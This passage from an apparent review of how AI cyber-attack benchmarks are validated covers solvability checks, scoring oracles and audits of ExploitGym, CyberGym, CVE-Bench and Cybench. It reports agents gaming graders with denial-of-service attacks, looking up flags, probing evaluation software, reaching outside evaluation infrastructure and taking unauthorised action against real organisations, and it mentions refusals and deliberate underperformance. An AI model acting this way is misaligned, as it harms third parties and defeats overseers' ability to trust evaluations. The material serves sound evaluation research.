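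| Budget | It enters the right password at once, while an agent would need hours to guess it |

A better script obtains each of these things the way an agent would have to. It reads the file name from the page and runs the password-guessing program until the program finds the password. But the script still relies on its author's knowledge of which weakness to use. This is unavoidable, since finding the weakness may be the skill under test, but the script therefore can't show whether the target gives a skilled attacker enough information to find it.

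The value of the check depends on how many broken tasks slip through it. Let v again be the probability that a task is solvable, here before the check, and let e be the share of unsolvable tasks that pass. If every solvable task passes, then the probability that a task is solvable, given that it passed, is

v / [v + (1 − v)e]

With v = 0.9, as in the earlier example, a check that catches 90% of broken tasks raises the probability to 0.989, while one that catches half raises it only to 0.947. The regulator in Kaur's example needed a sensitivity of at least 0.99, which would require the check to catch at least 91% of broken tasks, even if capable models never failed on a working one. A script full of privileged knowledge is unlikely to catch that many. Because e can't be determined from the solution scripts alone, measuring it would require deliberately breaking tasks and counting how many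 breaks the check finds.

A working reference solution also doesn't show that the oracle will accept other valid solutions. In the earlier web-server example, the oracle checks only for a new administrator account, so it will accept a reference solution that creates one but reject a takeover by other means. A second solution that uses a different method would test more, particularly if someone else writes it.

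### ExploitGym and flaws without known exploits

Some tasks have no reference solution. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) contains 898 exploit-development tasks built from real flaws. The agent receives the program, its source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. To succeed, the agent must run code with privileges it should not have and prove this by retrieving a flag.

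An input that triggers a flaw shows that the flaw exists and that an attacker can reach it, but a full exploit may still be impossible. For example, a bug might make a program write one byte past the end of the memory set aside for an image. A malformed image triggers the bug, but to take control, an attacker needs the byte to overwrite something important and needs some influence over its value. If the byte is always zero and always falls on unused space, the attacker can't use this bug to take control.

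A task can be impossible to solve even when its triggering input works, as the construction of ExploitGym shows. Google's testing service compiles programs with extra checks, called sanitizers, which stop the program at the first memory error. The triggering input therefore produces an obvious crash, but an attacker can't do anything further. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the programs without sanitizers. An evaluator who had checked only that the inputs caused crashes would have seen no reason to rebuild them.

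A solvable task can also be mistaken for an unsolvable one. One input crashed the debugging version of the V8 JavaScript engine but produced only an ordinary error message in the version that the agent had to attack. GPT-5.4 still developed it into a working exploit. An input that appears harmless on the deployed target is therefore poor evidence that the task is unsolvable.

Of the sources Wang and colleagues describe, only kernelCTF, a Google programme that collects Linux kernel exploits, supplied a full exploit with each entry. The success counts in the table are for the two strongest models, run with a two-hour limit and standard defences switched off.

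| Target | Tasks | Source of the triggering input | Full exploit supplied | Claude Mythos Preview | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs | 520 | Google's testing service, or Claude with human checks | No | 107 | 71 |
| V8 engine | 185 | Tests shipped with repairs, or human bug reports | No | 38 | 27 |
| Linux kernel | 193 | kernelCTF exploits cut down to a trigger, or automated crash reports | For kernelCTF entries only | 12 | 22 |

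At most 193 of the 898 tasks (21%) came with a known exploit, and the true number is lower because the kernel group also includes the automated crash reports. The kernelCTF exploits worked in Google's competition set-up, but ExploitGym adds its own sandbox and keeps the flag on a separate disk, so they might need changes before they could serve as reference solutions.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model may fail because the flaw cannot be exploited ("where success is impossible"), because it refuses the task, or because it misuses tools. They also argue that the shortage of published exploits has an advantage, because models are less likely to have seen the solutions in training.

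Claude Mythos Preview solved 157 tasks in its two-hour runs, the most in any single set of runs. Combining all the models' two-hour runs brings the total to 190, and adding six-hour runs by two of the models brings it to 239. No published run solved the other 659 of the 898 tasks (73%). Claude Mythos Preview therefore solved 17% of the solvable tasks in two hours if all 898 are solvable, or 66% if only the 239 are. The 66% figure is somewhat too high, since some kernelCTF tasks outside the 239 have known exploits, but the range is still far too wide to tell how close the model came to solving every solvable task.

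Comparisons between models are more reliable. GLM-5.1 solved four tasks, so it failed at least 235 that another agent solved. Those failures are good evidence that GLM-5.1 is weaker at this work, although its 23 refusals and the different scaffolds and time limits may explain some of them. Its failures on the other 659 tasks add very little evidence.

ExploitGym also shows how often strong agents exploit a flaw other than the specified one. Claude Mythos Preview did so for 69 of the 226 flags it captured, and GPT-5.5 for 90 of 210. ExploitGym does not count these captures as successes because it measures whether agents can exploit the specified flaw. The captures show that the target was running and that an attacker could reach the flag, but not whether the specified flaw is exploitable. In a few cases, the agent looked for another flaw because it had concluded that the specified one was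 not exploitable. The agent could be wrong, but its conclusion gives a human reviewer reason to check the task.

A solution for one configuration may fail in another. Wang and colleagues reran the 157 tasks that Claude Mythos Preview had solved, this time with standard defences switched on, and the model solved 45. Some of the other 112 may have become impossible rather than just harder. The original exploits don't show which of them can still be solved, because they worked on targets without the defences.

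### Checks before the run

Where a full solution is missing or would take too much work to write, evaluators can still check conditions that every valid run requires. *Silent Failures in Agentic Security Evaluation* (Shaw, 2026) developed such checks for tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in an email, file or database that an AI assistant will read. These tests measure resistance to attack rather than offensive capability, but the same construction faults can occur in both kinds of test.

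Shaw, an independent researcher, audited one benchmark and found that 39 of its 43 malicious texts had never reached the assistant. The software inserted the text only if a description of the data source exactly matched one of four fixed phrases. Otherwise it inserted nothing and gave no warning. Every run still finished normally and counted as an attack.

The same benchmark had tasks that the assistant could not complete. All the tasks shared a small set of emails and files, and many required files that weren't in it. The resulting "file not found" errors counted against the system under test. An earlier report had concluded that one small model, gemma4:12b, could not use tools, but in Shaw's corrected version the model made valid tool calls in all ten simple trials.

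Shaw distinguishes a test that merely has the right format from one that can measure what it claims to measure. The corrected software refuses to start if any of these conditions fails:

- the place where the malicious text should go exists,
- the legitimate task will cause the assistant to read that place,
- the attacker's success condition refers to tools and data that exist, and
- the environment contains what the legitimate task needs.

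A cyber evaluation could apply similar checks. Software can confirm that the flag file exists, the target is reachable from the agent's workstation, the installed program is the vulnerable version, and the flag in the environment matches the one the oracle is set to accept. These checks are quick, and failing any of them is a good reason to stop. Passing them all doesn't show that a route to the flag exists, because the components may all be present but not work together.

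Shaw's evidence comes from one benchmark, so 39 in 43 doesn't estimate how often such faults occur elsewhere. Nor did the undelivered texts lower the benchmark's scores. The reported success rate of attacks on one model was 62.8%, compared with 0% in the corrected version, partly because the original benchmark's oracle misclassified legitimate work as compromise.

### Impossible tasks at the AI Security Institute

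AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 post, describes a cyber evaluation that AISI staff had accidentally misconfigured, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. AISI doesn't explain the misconfiguration, so it is unclear whether running a reference solution would have revealed it.

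AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 runs on two cyber ranges in which some agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations. In a number of runs, an error in the prompt made it seem to the agent that the task could not be solved within the intended scope. Rerunning a solution script would not have revealed the error, because the script doesn't use the prompt.

AISI thinks near-impossible tasks probably push models towards breaking rules, but it doesn't think the prompt error fully explains this behaviour, since some agents broke rules even when they had the instructions they needed. It promised more checks that tasks are correctly specified and can be solved by the intended route. On 1 October, AISI reported in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had reassessed how it designs evaluations, one of three changes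 it had promised to make before resuming its highest-risk tests.

Rule-breaking also makes a success less reliable as evidence that a task can be solved. The behaviours AISI found included searching the internet for solutions and probing the evaluation software to see whether it would leak the answer. A model that obtains the flag this way could record a success on an impossible task. Evaluators need to read the record of the run and confirm that the agent attacked the target before they treat a success as proof that the task can be solved.

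### Automated audits

A reader who didn't write a task is well suited to finding errors in its instructions, and that reader can be a language model. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, Tu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built BenchGuard, which gives a model a task's instructions, reference solution, scoring script and environment configuration and asks it to find contradictions between them. They tested it mainly on scientific data analysis.

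In one example from Tu and colleagues, the instructions specified one file of heart recordings for the agent to analyse, but the reference solution read a different file. In another, the agent had to list drugs by their chemical structure, written as a line of text, but the scoring script searched for a drug's name. An agent that followed these instructions would fail, however skilled it was. Running the first task's reference solution would not have revealed the error, because the solution already used the file its author had in mind. Tu and colleagues attribute many such errors to task authors who have grown so used to their own solution that they no longer notice what the instructions leave out.

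BenchGuard helped find 12 defects in ScienceAgentBench, a benchmark of 102 tasks, and the benchmark's developers confirmed them. Some of these defects made tasks unsolvable. The 12 can't show what share of defects the method finds, because the audit itself produced the list. A second test is more informative because human experts had independently revised 17 of 50 tasks in a biology benchmark. Tu and colleagues divided those revisions into 24 separate issues. The best single model identified 13 of them exactly, and five models together identified 20.

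The five models also produced 383 findings, of which 272 matched none of the experts' revisions. Tu and colleagues reviewed these and judged 24 to be strong candidates for real inconsistencies, describing five distinct problems. The false alarms are tolerable because the audit cost less than $15 and the review took under an hour. The missed defects matter more to anyone who wants to treat a clean audit as proof that a task is solvable.

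Tu and colleagues did not test BenchGuard on cyber evaluations. It could plausibly catch a prompt that names the wrong port or a flag format that the scorer rejects. Its main version reads the files without running anything, so it would probably miss a service that crashes on startup or a change in Kali that doesn't alter the benchmark's files. Language-model audits and reference solutions mostly catch different faults, and an evaluator can feasibly use both.

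### Tasks that every model fails

Evaluators can also search their results for tasks that no model has ever solved. How suspicious such a task is depends on the difficulty of the suite. Suppose that 10% of tasks are unsolvable and that every model also fails a share h of the solvable ones. The chance that a universally failed task is unsolvable is then

0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9h)

In an easy suite with h = 0.05, this is 69%, and someone should inspect the task before publishing any scores. In a hard suite with h = 0.5, it is 18%. Most of ExploitGym's tasks have no recorded success, so universal failure on a task there is only weak evidence that it can't be solved as deployed.

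Evidence about whether a task can be solved improves as models do. A success that holds up under review shows that the task can be solved in the installation where it happened, and the number of solved tasks in ExploitGym rose from 157 to 239 as Wang and colleagues added other models and longer runs. If new models solve most of a group of similar tasks but one task stays at zero, there is stronger reason to inspect it. Logs can also help, because models that approach tasks differently seldom fail at the same command with the same error message unless the environment is at fault. Similarly, if several models solved a task in March and all of them fail it in June, the task probably broke in between.

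## How an environment recognises a successful attack

A working reference solution shows that the oracle accepts one successful attack. An agent may succeed by another method, or produce the same evidence without attacking anything, and whether it is then scored correctly depends on what the oracle checks.

### The oracle problem

In software testing, an "oracle" is whatever determines whether a program behaved correctly. A sorting program is easy to judge, because a few lines of code can check that its output is in order and contains the same items as the input. A program that calculates the stress in a bridge is much harder to judge, because checking its answer requires knowing the stress, which is what the program was written to find out. Testers call this the oracle problem. They usually settle for partial evidence, such as whether the program crashes, agrees with an older version, or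 gives an answer that an engineer finds plausible.

A cyber evaluator wants to know whether the agent used a weakness to make the target do something it should have prevented. No instrument measures this directly, so the oracle checks for a by-product of the attack, such as a secret text, a log entry or a crash, which counts as proof. The oracle can be wrong because a real attack may leave a different by-product, or because something other than the attack may produce the expected one.

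### Flag matching

The most common oracle compares the text the agent submits with the flag the evaluator planted. This check takes almost no compute and suits any attack that ends in reading a secret. Generating a random flag for each run also prevents an agent from succeeding by submitting one memorised from its training data. *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026) did this for all but 2 of the 154 tests in which a script had to retrieve a flag.

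Flag matching misses an agent that produces a working attack but never submits the result. Saebo and colleagues saved the files that agents left behind, even when a run ended in a refusal, and tested those files separately. For two models, 12 runs that ended in a refusal had already produced a working attack, but an oracle that examined only formal submissions would have recorded them as failures.

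A flag check accepts a false success when the agent gets the flag from somewhere other than the attack, because a match shows only that the agent has the text. *CYBERBINGYM* (Wijayadi, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats a match as necessary but insufficient. In each of its 100 tasks, the agent receives the vulnerable and repaired versions of a compiled program, without source code, and must use the flaw to read a flag on another machine. The researchers read the run records and reject flags that came from the surrounding test environment or from a command feature the target program already offered.

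### Checks of system state

Some attacks produce no secret to hand in. For these, the oracle can inspect the target afterwards for a new administrator account, a changed database record or a log entry. This state check misses any successful attack whose result is not on its list, such as the earlier takeover that created no new account. Under the checklist by Zhu and colleagues, the list should cover every state a successful attack could produce, which is difficult when agents keep finding new methods.

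A state check accepts a false success when the agent can produce the listed state without completing the attack. This happened in CVE-Bench, the benchmark of flawed web applications. Some of its tasks call for time-based database injection, a way of extracting data from a website that never displays it. The attacker inserts a yes-or-no question into a database query, with an instruction to pause if the answer is yes, and measures how long the website takes to reply. CVE-Bench's oracle searched the database log for the pause command. But the log included parts of queries that the database skipped, so the command could appear there without causing a pause.

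A later post, *CVE-Bench v2.0* (Zhu, Kellermann and Kang), describes the correction. Agents must now extract data from a specific column of the database, which requires the attack to work. The change affected nine tasks and lowered agents' success rates by up to 32.5%. Zhu and colleagues' earlier paper rounds this to 33% "in absolute terms", so the figure is in percentage points. The typical error was probably smaller than this maximum.

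The developers also corrected two tasks that had counted a failed login as a success. They removed a start-up race condition that could make results depend on whether the web application or the scoring software was ready first.

### Observed attack effects

An evaluator can also set up the target so that a real attack has a visible effect, and then watch for that effect. *ULYSSES* (Oke, Kotalwar and colleagues, 2026) does this for eight kinds of attack on web applications. To test whether an agent can read forbidden files, it plants a random secret in one of them and asks the agent for the file's contents. To test whether the agent can run commands on the target, it waits for the target to connect to a listener, a program that records incoming connections.

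This method misses attacks whose effects the evaluator has not arranged to observe. Oke and colleagues' oracle does not cover denial-of-service attacks, which make a service unavailable, or cross-site scripting, which runs the attacker's code in another visitor's browser, so an agent that carried out either would get no credit.

An oracle accepts a false success when the agent can cause the effect it checks for without attacking the target. In one kind of CVE-Bench task, the agent had to make a web application contact a forbidden server, and the oracle checked only whether the server had been contacted. The agent's own machine was on the same network and could reach the server, so agents could pass without touching the application. The developers became suspicious when an agent based on GPT-4o, a fairly weak model for this work, kept succeeding at a relatively complex task. They changed the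 server to accept connections only from the web application.

Closing this path affected three tasks and lowered success rates by up to 10%. Neither account specifies whether this is a fall in percentage points or a relative fall. From a rate of 50%, a 10-point fall would leave 40%, and a relative fall of 10% would leave 45%. Oke and colleagues prevent the same error with network rules that let only the target's machine reach the listeners.

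### Crash comparison

Many flaws in C and C++ programs cause a crash when triggered. An evaluator can therefore run the agent's input on both a vulnerable and a repaired version of the program. The attempt counts as a success if only the vulnerable version crashes. The repaired version is meant to filter out inputs that crash the program for some other reason.

CyberGym, a benchmark of 1,507 flaws from open-source projects, uses this method. In its main setting, the agent receives a description of the flaw and the vulnerable source code, and must write an input that triggers the flaw. *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation* (Ding and Wu, 2026) examines the benchmark's materials and one complete run by GLM-5.3, a Zhipu AI model. In that run, the agent could test inputs on the vulnerable version but got no results from the repaired one.

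Crash comparison misses a real success if the repair is incomplete. One CyberGym task concerns rawspeed, a library for reading raw camera files. The library could read past the end of a row of pixels while decompressing it. The repair added a check to the code for red and blue pixels but not to the code for green ones. GLM-5.3's input crashed the vulnerable version at the right place. It also crashed the repaired version in the same function, probably through the unchecked green code, so crash comparison rejected it.

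The oracle can record a false success if the vulnerable and repaired versions differ by more than one repair. In a task about HarfBuzz, a library that arranges text for display, the intended flaw was in the code that reads one kind of font table. GLM-5.3's input triggered a different flaw, in the code for another font format. The repaired version also fixed that flaw, so only the vulnerable version crashed and the oracle recorded a success.

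### The audit of CyberGym

Ding and Wu treated the defect behind each task's original crash report as the intended one. They checked whether the description, the listed repair and the two program versions all matched it. A DeepSeek language model labelled every task in two separate rounds with the same instructions. The labels matched for 1,400 tasks. Two experts independently judged each of the other 107, and a third settled any disagreement.

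After two later corrections, the audit labelled 338 of the 1,507 tasks (22.4%) as inconsistent.

| Problem | Tasks | Possible effect in the main setting |
|---|---|---|
| The repaired version still contains part of the intended defect | 178 | The oracle rejects an input that triggers the intended defect |
| The description also fits a separate defect that remains after the repair | 27 | The oracle rejects an input that fits the description |
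| The description and the listed repair both concern another defect | 110 | The agent looks for the wrong defect |
| Only the description is misleading | 14 | The agent looks in the wrong place |
| Only the listed repair is wrong | 9 | None, because neither the agent nor the oracle uses it |

Another 39 tasks, all among the 110 in the third row, had incomplete repairs, for a total of 217. CyberGym had earlier reported 18 incomplete repairs and described updating the affected versions.

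An inconsistent task can still be solvable. GLM-5.3 passed 234 of the 338 inconsistent tasks (69%), compared with 90% of the others. Ding and Wu did not control for difficulty or type of flaw, so the inconsistencies may explain only part of this gap.

To check the labels, two reviewers independently judged a sample of 90 of the 1,400 tasks on which the two rounds had agreed, without seeing the existing labels. They changed two labels, both from inconsistent to consistent. All 40 sampled tasks with a clean label kept it, so the 95% upper limit on undetected inconsistencies in that group is about 7.5%, or 85 of its 1,134 tasks.

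Ding and Wu also assessed which defect each of GLM-5.3's final inputs had triggered. If an input crashed only the vulnerable version, a program checked whether the type of crash and the last three of the project's own functions involved matched those in the original report. If they matched, the input was counted as triggering the intended defect. The DeepSeek model reviewed nearly all the remaining crashes that had usable reports, tracing the cause of each in the source code.

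| Final input | Tasks | Intended defect | Another defect | Insufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crashed only the vulnerable version (recorded success) | 1,286 | 1,187 | 89 | 10 |
| Crashed both versions (recorded failure) | 149 | 20 | 124 | 5 |
| Caused no crash, or was missing (recorded failure) | 72 | not assessed | not assessed | not assessed |

If these verdicts are right, 6.9% of the recorded successes triggered the wrong defect. The oracle accepted 1,187 of the 1,207 inputs that triggered the intended defect, so g in the earlier formula (the probability that the oracle accepts a real success) is about 0.98. The 20 rejected inputs make up 9% of the 221 recorded failures. CyberGym's oracle therefore seems to have rejected few of GLM-5.3's real successes, although more than a fifth of the tasks have inconsistent materials.

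These figures are less certain than the inconsistency labels, because nobody independently validated the verdicts on which defect an input triggered. Ding and Wu acknowledge this and give no error rate. Two different defects can cause crashes in the same functions, so the 782 verdicts that rest on matching crash reports may include some inputs that triggered the wrong defect. The model's reviews could be wrong in either direction. The run also covers only one model, with one attempt per task, and a model that produces different inputs could lose more successes.

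Inconsistent materials don't explain all the false successes. Of the 1,052 successes on tasks with no known inconsistency, 39 (3.7%) apparently triggered another defect, as in the HarfBuzz case. On tasks where the description and the listed repair both concerned another defect, 28 of 70 successes (40%) apparently did so. An agent that followed such a description may have done exactly what it was instructed to do.

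### Strict and permissive oracles

Suppose a mock company runs an old photo-gallery program with a published flaw, and the flag is on the same server. The agent ignores the flaw, guesses the administrator's weak password and reads the flag. Counting this as a success is a false positive if the evaluator is testing whether the model can exploit the published flaw. But if the evaluator wants to know whether the model can break into a poorly maintained server, rejecting the flag is a false negative.

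Saebo and colleagues use a strict oracle in the CyberDualEval tests that require a working attack. In the tests on running services, the agent submits a script, and the evaluator runs it against a vulnerable target and a repaired one, each with a planted flag. The script must retrieve the flag from the vulnerable target and fail on the repaired one. The repaired target must also still be working afterwards, because no script could retrieve the flag from a server that had stopped working.

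This comparison is meant to deny credit for other vulnerabilities, which models occasionally exploit after failing with the intended one. In the photo-gallery example, the guessed password would work on both servers, so the oracle would record a failure even though the agent had broken in.

ExploitGym's results suggest how large this effect can be. The benchmark credits only exploits of the specified flaw, so it recorded 120 of GPT-5.5's 210 captured flags as successes. For an evaluator who wants to know whether a model can capture the flag through any flaw, g would be 0.57 for GPT-5.5 and 0.69 for Claude Mythos Preview.

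Wijayadi and colleagues score two results separately. The agent must supply an input that crashes only the vulnerable version, which shows that it has found the repaired flaw. It can then earn credit for capturing the flag through any vulnerability. OpenAI's Codex agent, running GPT-5.6, found the repaired flaw in 88 of the 100 tasks and captured the flag in 20. In several successful runs, Codex rejected the repaired flaw as too weak to be useful and searched for a better one. A strict oracle would have recorded these runs as failures, even though choosing which flaw to pursue is a useful skill for an attacker.

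The choice of oracle can also change the score for the same work by the agent. GLM-5.3 would have scored 95.2% on CyberGym if every crash of the vulnerable version had counted. It scored 85.3% under CyberGym's own comparison, and would score 78.8% if it also had to trigger the intended defect.

Which oracle is right depends on the claim that the score will support:

| Claim about the model | What should count as a success | Why |
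|---|---|---|
| It can or cannot exploit a particular published flaw | An attack through that flaw | Another route does not test this skill |
| It is better than another model at developing exploits | An attack through the specified flaw | Both models then have to solve the same problem |
| It can or cannot find flaws unaided | Any flaw that the evaluator can confirm | The agent has no way of knowing which one the evaluator has in mind |
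| It can or cannot break into a system of this kind | Any real attack on the system | An attacker can use whichever route works |

A benchmark's rules for success can depend on what the agent is told about the flaw. When an agent in CyberDualEval has to find and explain a flaw without a description, the benchmark also accepts other flaws that the researchers have verified in the same files. Oke and colleagues' oracle normally accepts any vulnerability that produces the right effect, which they call being "mechanism blind". When the agent has information about a specific flaw, they also check that the attack used the expected web address and method, but they don't require this when the agent has to find a flaw by itself.

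Evaluators can sometimes avoid the choice by changing the target. Three CVE-Bench tasks involve different flaws in the same version of LoLLMS. CVE-Bench restricts the program differently for each task so that the flaws cannot all be exploited at once. A permissive oracle can then support a narrow claim, but only if the evaluator knows all the other routes and has removed them.

The choice matters most when developers cite low scores as evidence of safety, because a strict oracle can record a failure when the agent got in another way. To support the broader claim that a model cannot break in, an evaluator should record both whether the agent compromised the target and which flaw it used. Evaluators can still use the strict score to compare models.

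Even a permissive oracle needs a definition of what counts as a real attack. Wijayadi and colleagues reject flags that the agent obtained through a program's built-in command feature. That rule makes sense in a test of whether agents can exploit memory errors. But in a real company, an exposed command feature could be a serious security hole that an intruder would use.

### Model and human review

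A person or language model can also decide whether an attempt succeeded by reading the agent's answer or the record of its run. This suits tasks with no single by-product to check, such as explaining why a piece of code is unsafe. A reviewer can miss a real success if the decisive command is one line among thousands, or if the agent used a method the reviewer doesn't know.

A reviewer can also accept an empty or unfounded claim. Zhu and colleagues found that in the web-browsing benchmark WebArena, the language model that judges some tasks accepted an empty reply as correct. They recommend measuring a judge's accuracy and consistency in a pilot experiment before relying on it.

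Agents are especially poor judges of their own attacks. Oke and colleagues compared agents' claims with known answers on small synthetic web applications, some vulnerable and some safe. Only 42% of the successes claimed by their multi-agent system were real, and only 19% of those claimed by a simpler agent with the same tools. These agents were judging their own work, so the figures don't show how well an independent model would judge the attacks. Oke and colleagues give their own oracle a precision of 100% "by construction", meaning they assumed this figure rather than measuring it.

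Evaluators can sometimes avoid needing a reviewer by asking a more structured question. In the explanation tasks that it scores for accuracy, CyberDualEval has the agent choose the type of flaw from a fixed list and give the file and lines where it occurs. A program then compares these with a hidden answer, so no model has to grade free text. This makes the score consistent, but an agent that understands the flaw will still fail if it marks the wrong lines.

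### Measured rates of cheating

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, used an AI tool to search its old test records for cheating. Hamin and Edelman distinguish two kinds of cheating in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*. In solution contamination, the model obtains information that improperly reveals the answer. In grader gaming, it exploits a gap in the scoring to get credit without doing the intended task.

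On Cybench, 0.3% of the records contained a success due to solution contamination, typically because the model searched the internet for published walkthroughs. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, 4.80% contained a success due to grader gaming, in which models crashed the server with a generic denial-of-service attack instead of exploiting the listed flaw. Both figures are lower bounds, since the search for such cases may have missed some.

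Cheating can account for a larger share of the successes than of the runs. If agents succeeded in 20% of CVE-Bench runs, for example, cheating in 4.8% of runs would account for 24% of the successes. In the runs where agents cheated, the server did go down, so the oracle correctly detected an effect. These runs are evidence that the models can disrupt an unprotected server, but not that they can exploit the listed flaw.

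### Tracing a flag back to its source

The record of a run can show how the agent obtained a flag. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) examines the records of 1,435 attempts by six models on 240 challenges from four benchmarks, including Cybench. The paper's software puts each run's commands and responses in order, then finds the first place where the flag appears and the first step that really attacks the target. A success counts as genuine if the target revealed the flag after such an attack.

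Language models from two companies labelled the runs separately. People reviewed all 127 cases in which the flag first appeared in the agent's own reasoning. They concluded that in 115 cases the agent had worked out the flag, and in nine it had recalled the flag from training.

| How the agent obtained the flag | Share of 1,056 recovered flags |
|---|---|
| Through an attack that the agent carried out | 72.9% |
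| By reasoning that people verified, without an observed attack | 10.9% |
| Without either kind of support | 16.2% |

In 151 of the cases in the last row, the environment exposed the flag directly, while in only 17 did the agent recall it or look it up elsewhere. The 16.2% therefore mostly reflects badly protected flags. An agent that comes across an exposed flag while looking around has not necessarily cheated, but its success is weak evidence of its ability to attack.

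Milner and colleagues found that 31.0% of the flags recovered on Cybench had no support. This figure is not interchangeable with CAISI's 0.3%, because Milner's group counted exposed flags as well as cheating and calculated its percentage from recovered flags, whereas CAISI used all records. The two groups also used different models and test set-ups.

Counting only flags that came from an executed attack lowered the models' scores by 17.4% to 22.6%, apparently in percentage points, since 27.1% of all recovered flags fail this requirement. It also changed the models' ranking. The correlation between the old and new rankings was 0.60, where 1 would mean no change. The rule is too strict for some purposes because it also discards answers the agent correctly worked out by reasoning.

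To check the labels, security researchers judged 92 cases again without seeing the software's verdict. They agreed with the software on 93.5% of the cases it had labelled genuine successes and 86.7% of those in which it had found no attack. The software may therefore have missed some real attacks. Milner and colleagues also concede that on very easy challenges, even a person can't always tell an attack from a shortcut.

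A simpler check would use far fewer resources, but the one tested did not work. It searched for suspicious keywords in the command that first produced the flag. It marked 29.0% of the unsupported successes and 28.2% of the genuine ones as suspicious, so it barely distinguished between them. The same command can be part of a careful analysis or can print an exposed flag, depending on what came before it.

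Reading successful runs can also expose broken tasks. In one Cybench challenge, the agent could not reach the target because the target's network address did not resolve. The agent found the organisers' published solution online and submitted the flag from it. The task appeared to work because the run scored as a success, but an agent could not have solved it in that environment without looking up the answer.

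Evaluators can examine failed runs in the same way to find successes that the oracle missed. A program can search each failed run for the planted flag to find agents that read it but submitted it in the wrong format or ran out of time. If the attack should have left a different by-product, the evaluator can rerun the agent's saved files against a fresh target, as Saebo and colleagues did with the refused runs.

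## Whether the agent reached the skill being tested

An agent that has the skill can still fail a solvable task with a sound oracle because it refuses, loses a tool, runs out of budget or gets stuck before it reaches the flaw. In the earlier formula for sensitivity, these cases lower r, the probability that the agent exercises the skill in a given attempt. A reference solution reveals few of them, because running a script doesn't involve refusals or getting stuck, so evaluators have to look at what the agent did.

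### Refusals in 6,390 transcripts

AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from its private capture-the-flag tests. Each transcript records one attempt, including the instructions, the model's messages and commands, and the tools' output. Nine models from two unnamed developers each made ten attempts at each of 71 tasks. An attempt ended when the model submitted the right flag, filled its context window (the most text it can process at once) or used 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

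The developers released these models between February 2024 and May 2025, so the review illustrates a method and does not measure current performance. The newest model from each developer solved 55% of the tasks at least once. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that by May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had success rates near 100% on the longest tasks in AISI's narrower cyber suite, with the same token limit.

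The reviewers first read a sample of failed attempts and noted anything that looked like a fault. They then plotted the length of every transcript. About 30% of the transcripts from one model, B4, were around 800 messages long. In these, 95% of the model's messages were versions of an apology for being unable to comply, and B4 usually submitted the apology as a flag. It called the flag-submission tool 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The oracle correctly rejected the apologies, but B4 had not engaged with the task in about 30% of its attempts, and the pass rate did not show this.

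B4's refusals, like other persistent obstacles, would have lowered its score more if they fell on the same tasks every time. If a model solves a task in three out of ten attempts when it tries, refusing a random 30% of attempts lowers its chance of at least one success in ten from 97% to 91%. Refusing every attempt at 30% of the tasks lowers its average chance across the suite to 68%. AISI describes B4 as not attempting a third of the tasks, which suggests that it refused the same tasks each time, but the published figure counts attempts. AISI concludes only that B4 might have achieved a much higher pass rate.

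A keyword search easily finds outright refusals. Three other models started a task and later stopped, declaring it impossible, asking the user for help or writing instructions for the user to follow. AISI calls these soft refusals. Whenever a message contained no command, the scaffold prompted the model to continue, so a model could use up much of its budget without doing anything to the target. Three of the older models issued a command in fewer than 75% of their messages. Different prompts might have raised this rate.

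One model ended an attempt with a long, flowery message saying it had no access to the program it was supposed to analyse. AISI treats this as resignation, but the message would be accurate if the file were missing. An evaluator should therefore check that the file is there before classifying the failure.

The review's methods also gave different impressions of how often B5 refused. When another language model scanned B5's attempts at ten unsolved tasks, it found hardly any refusals. A keyword search found a standard refusal phrase in 10% of B5's transcripts and a usage-policy warning in 31%. AISI recommends checking results by several methods and publishing the outcome of the checks. Running one scan on ten failed attempts from each of the nine models cost about £30.

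A model can also lower its score by deliberately underperforming, and a working reference solution does not exclude this.

### Varying the budget and the tools

A transcript can show that an agent ran out of tokens or lost a tool, but not whether it would otherwise have succeeded. National institutes tested this directly in the cyber part of their joint exercise by running each task ten times and then changing one setting at a time. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports the results for two open models, labelled E and F, on Cybench and on the 79 easier tasks of InterCode.

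| Setting | Change | Effect on success |
|---|---|---|
| Token limit | From 2.5 million to 5 million | Almost none |
| Temperature (randomness of the model's output) | Values from 0.55 to 1.15 | Model E did worse at high values, while Model F barely changed |
| Prompt | Two versions with added guidance on reasoning | No significant effect |
| Tools | Withdrew the command shell or the Python tool | Slightly lower scores, but no significant effect |

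Model E ran out of tokens in about 81% of its failed Cybench attempts, but doubling the limit hardly helped. Both models made most of their gains before one million tokens, and Model E spent much of the remaining budget repeating itself. In 29% of its attempts, it issued the same command at least three times in a row. Model F reached the limit in only 19% of its failed Cybench attempts, because it often called a tool for giving up.

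This finding doesn't carry over to stronger models. Models E and F succeeded in only about a tenth of their Cybench attempts. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* describes an AISI chart in which GPT-4o's progress on a cyber range levels off early, while the newest models' progress climbs steeply after the first million tokens. On a harder AISI range, GPT-6.2 Astra's median run used 73.1 million tokens, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A limit of 2.5 million tokens would have made at least half of those runs fail. Evaluators therefore need to repeat the budget comparison for each new generation of models.

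When the institutes withdrew a tool, they left the underlying program installed, so the agents ran shell commands from inside Python, or Python from the shell. This workaround used a lot of tokens. Model F's token use on InterCode rose about 120-fold without the Python tool. An agent with a small token budget might have failed only because it ran out of tokens.

The institutes also found unplanned faults. A keyword search flagged possible environment errors, such as missing files and timeouts, in 40% of Model F's failed InterCode cases and 13% of Model E's. One prompt told the agent to use "encrypt.txt", but the file was named "encrypt.py", and four of ten attempts failed as a result. Seah and colleagues judge that the affected tasks were still solvable and that more capable models would probably have worked around the errors. Such faults can therefore lower a weak model's score more than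 a strong one's.

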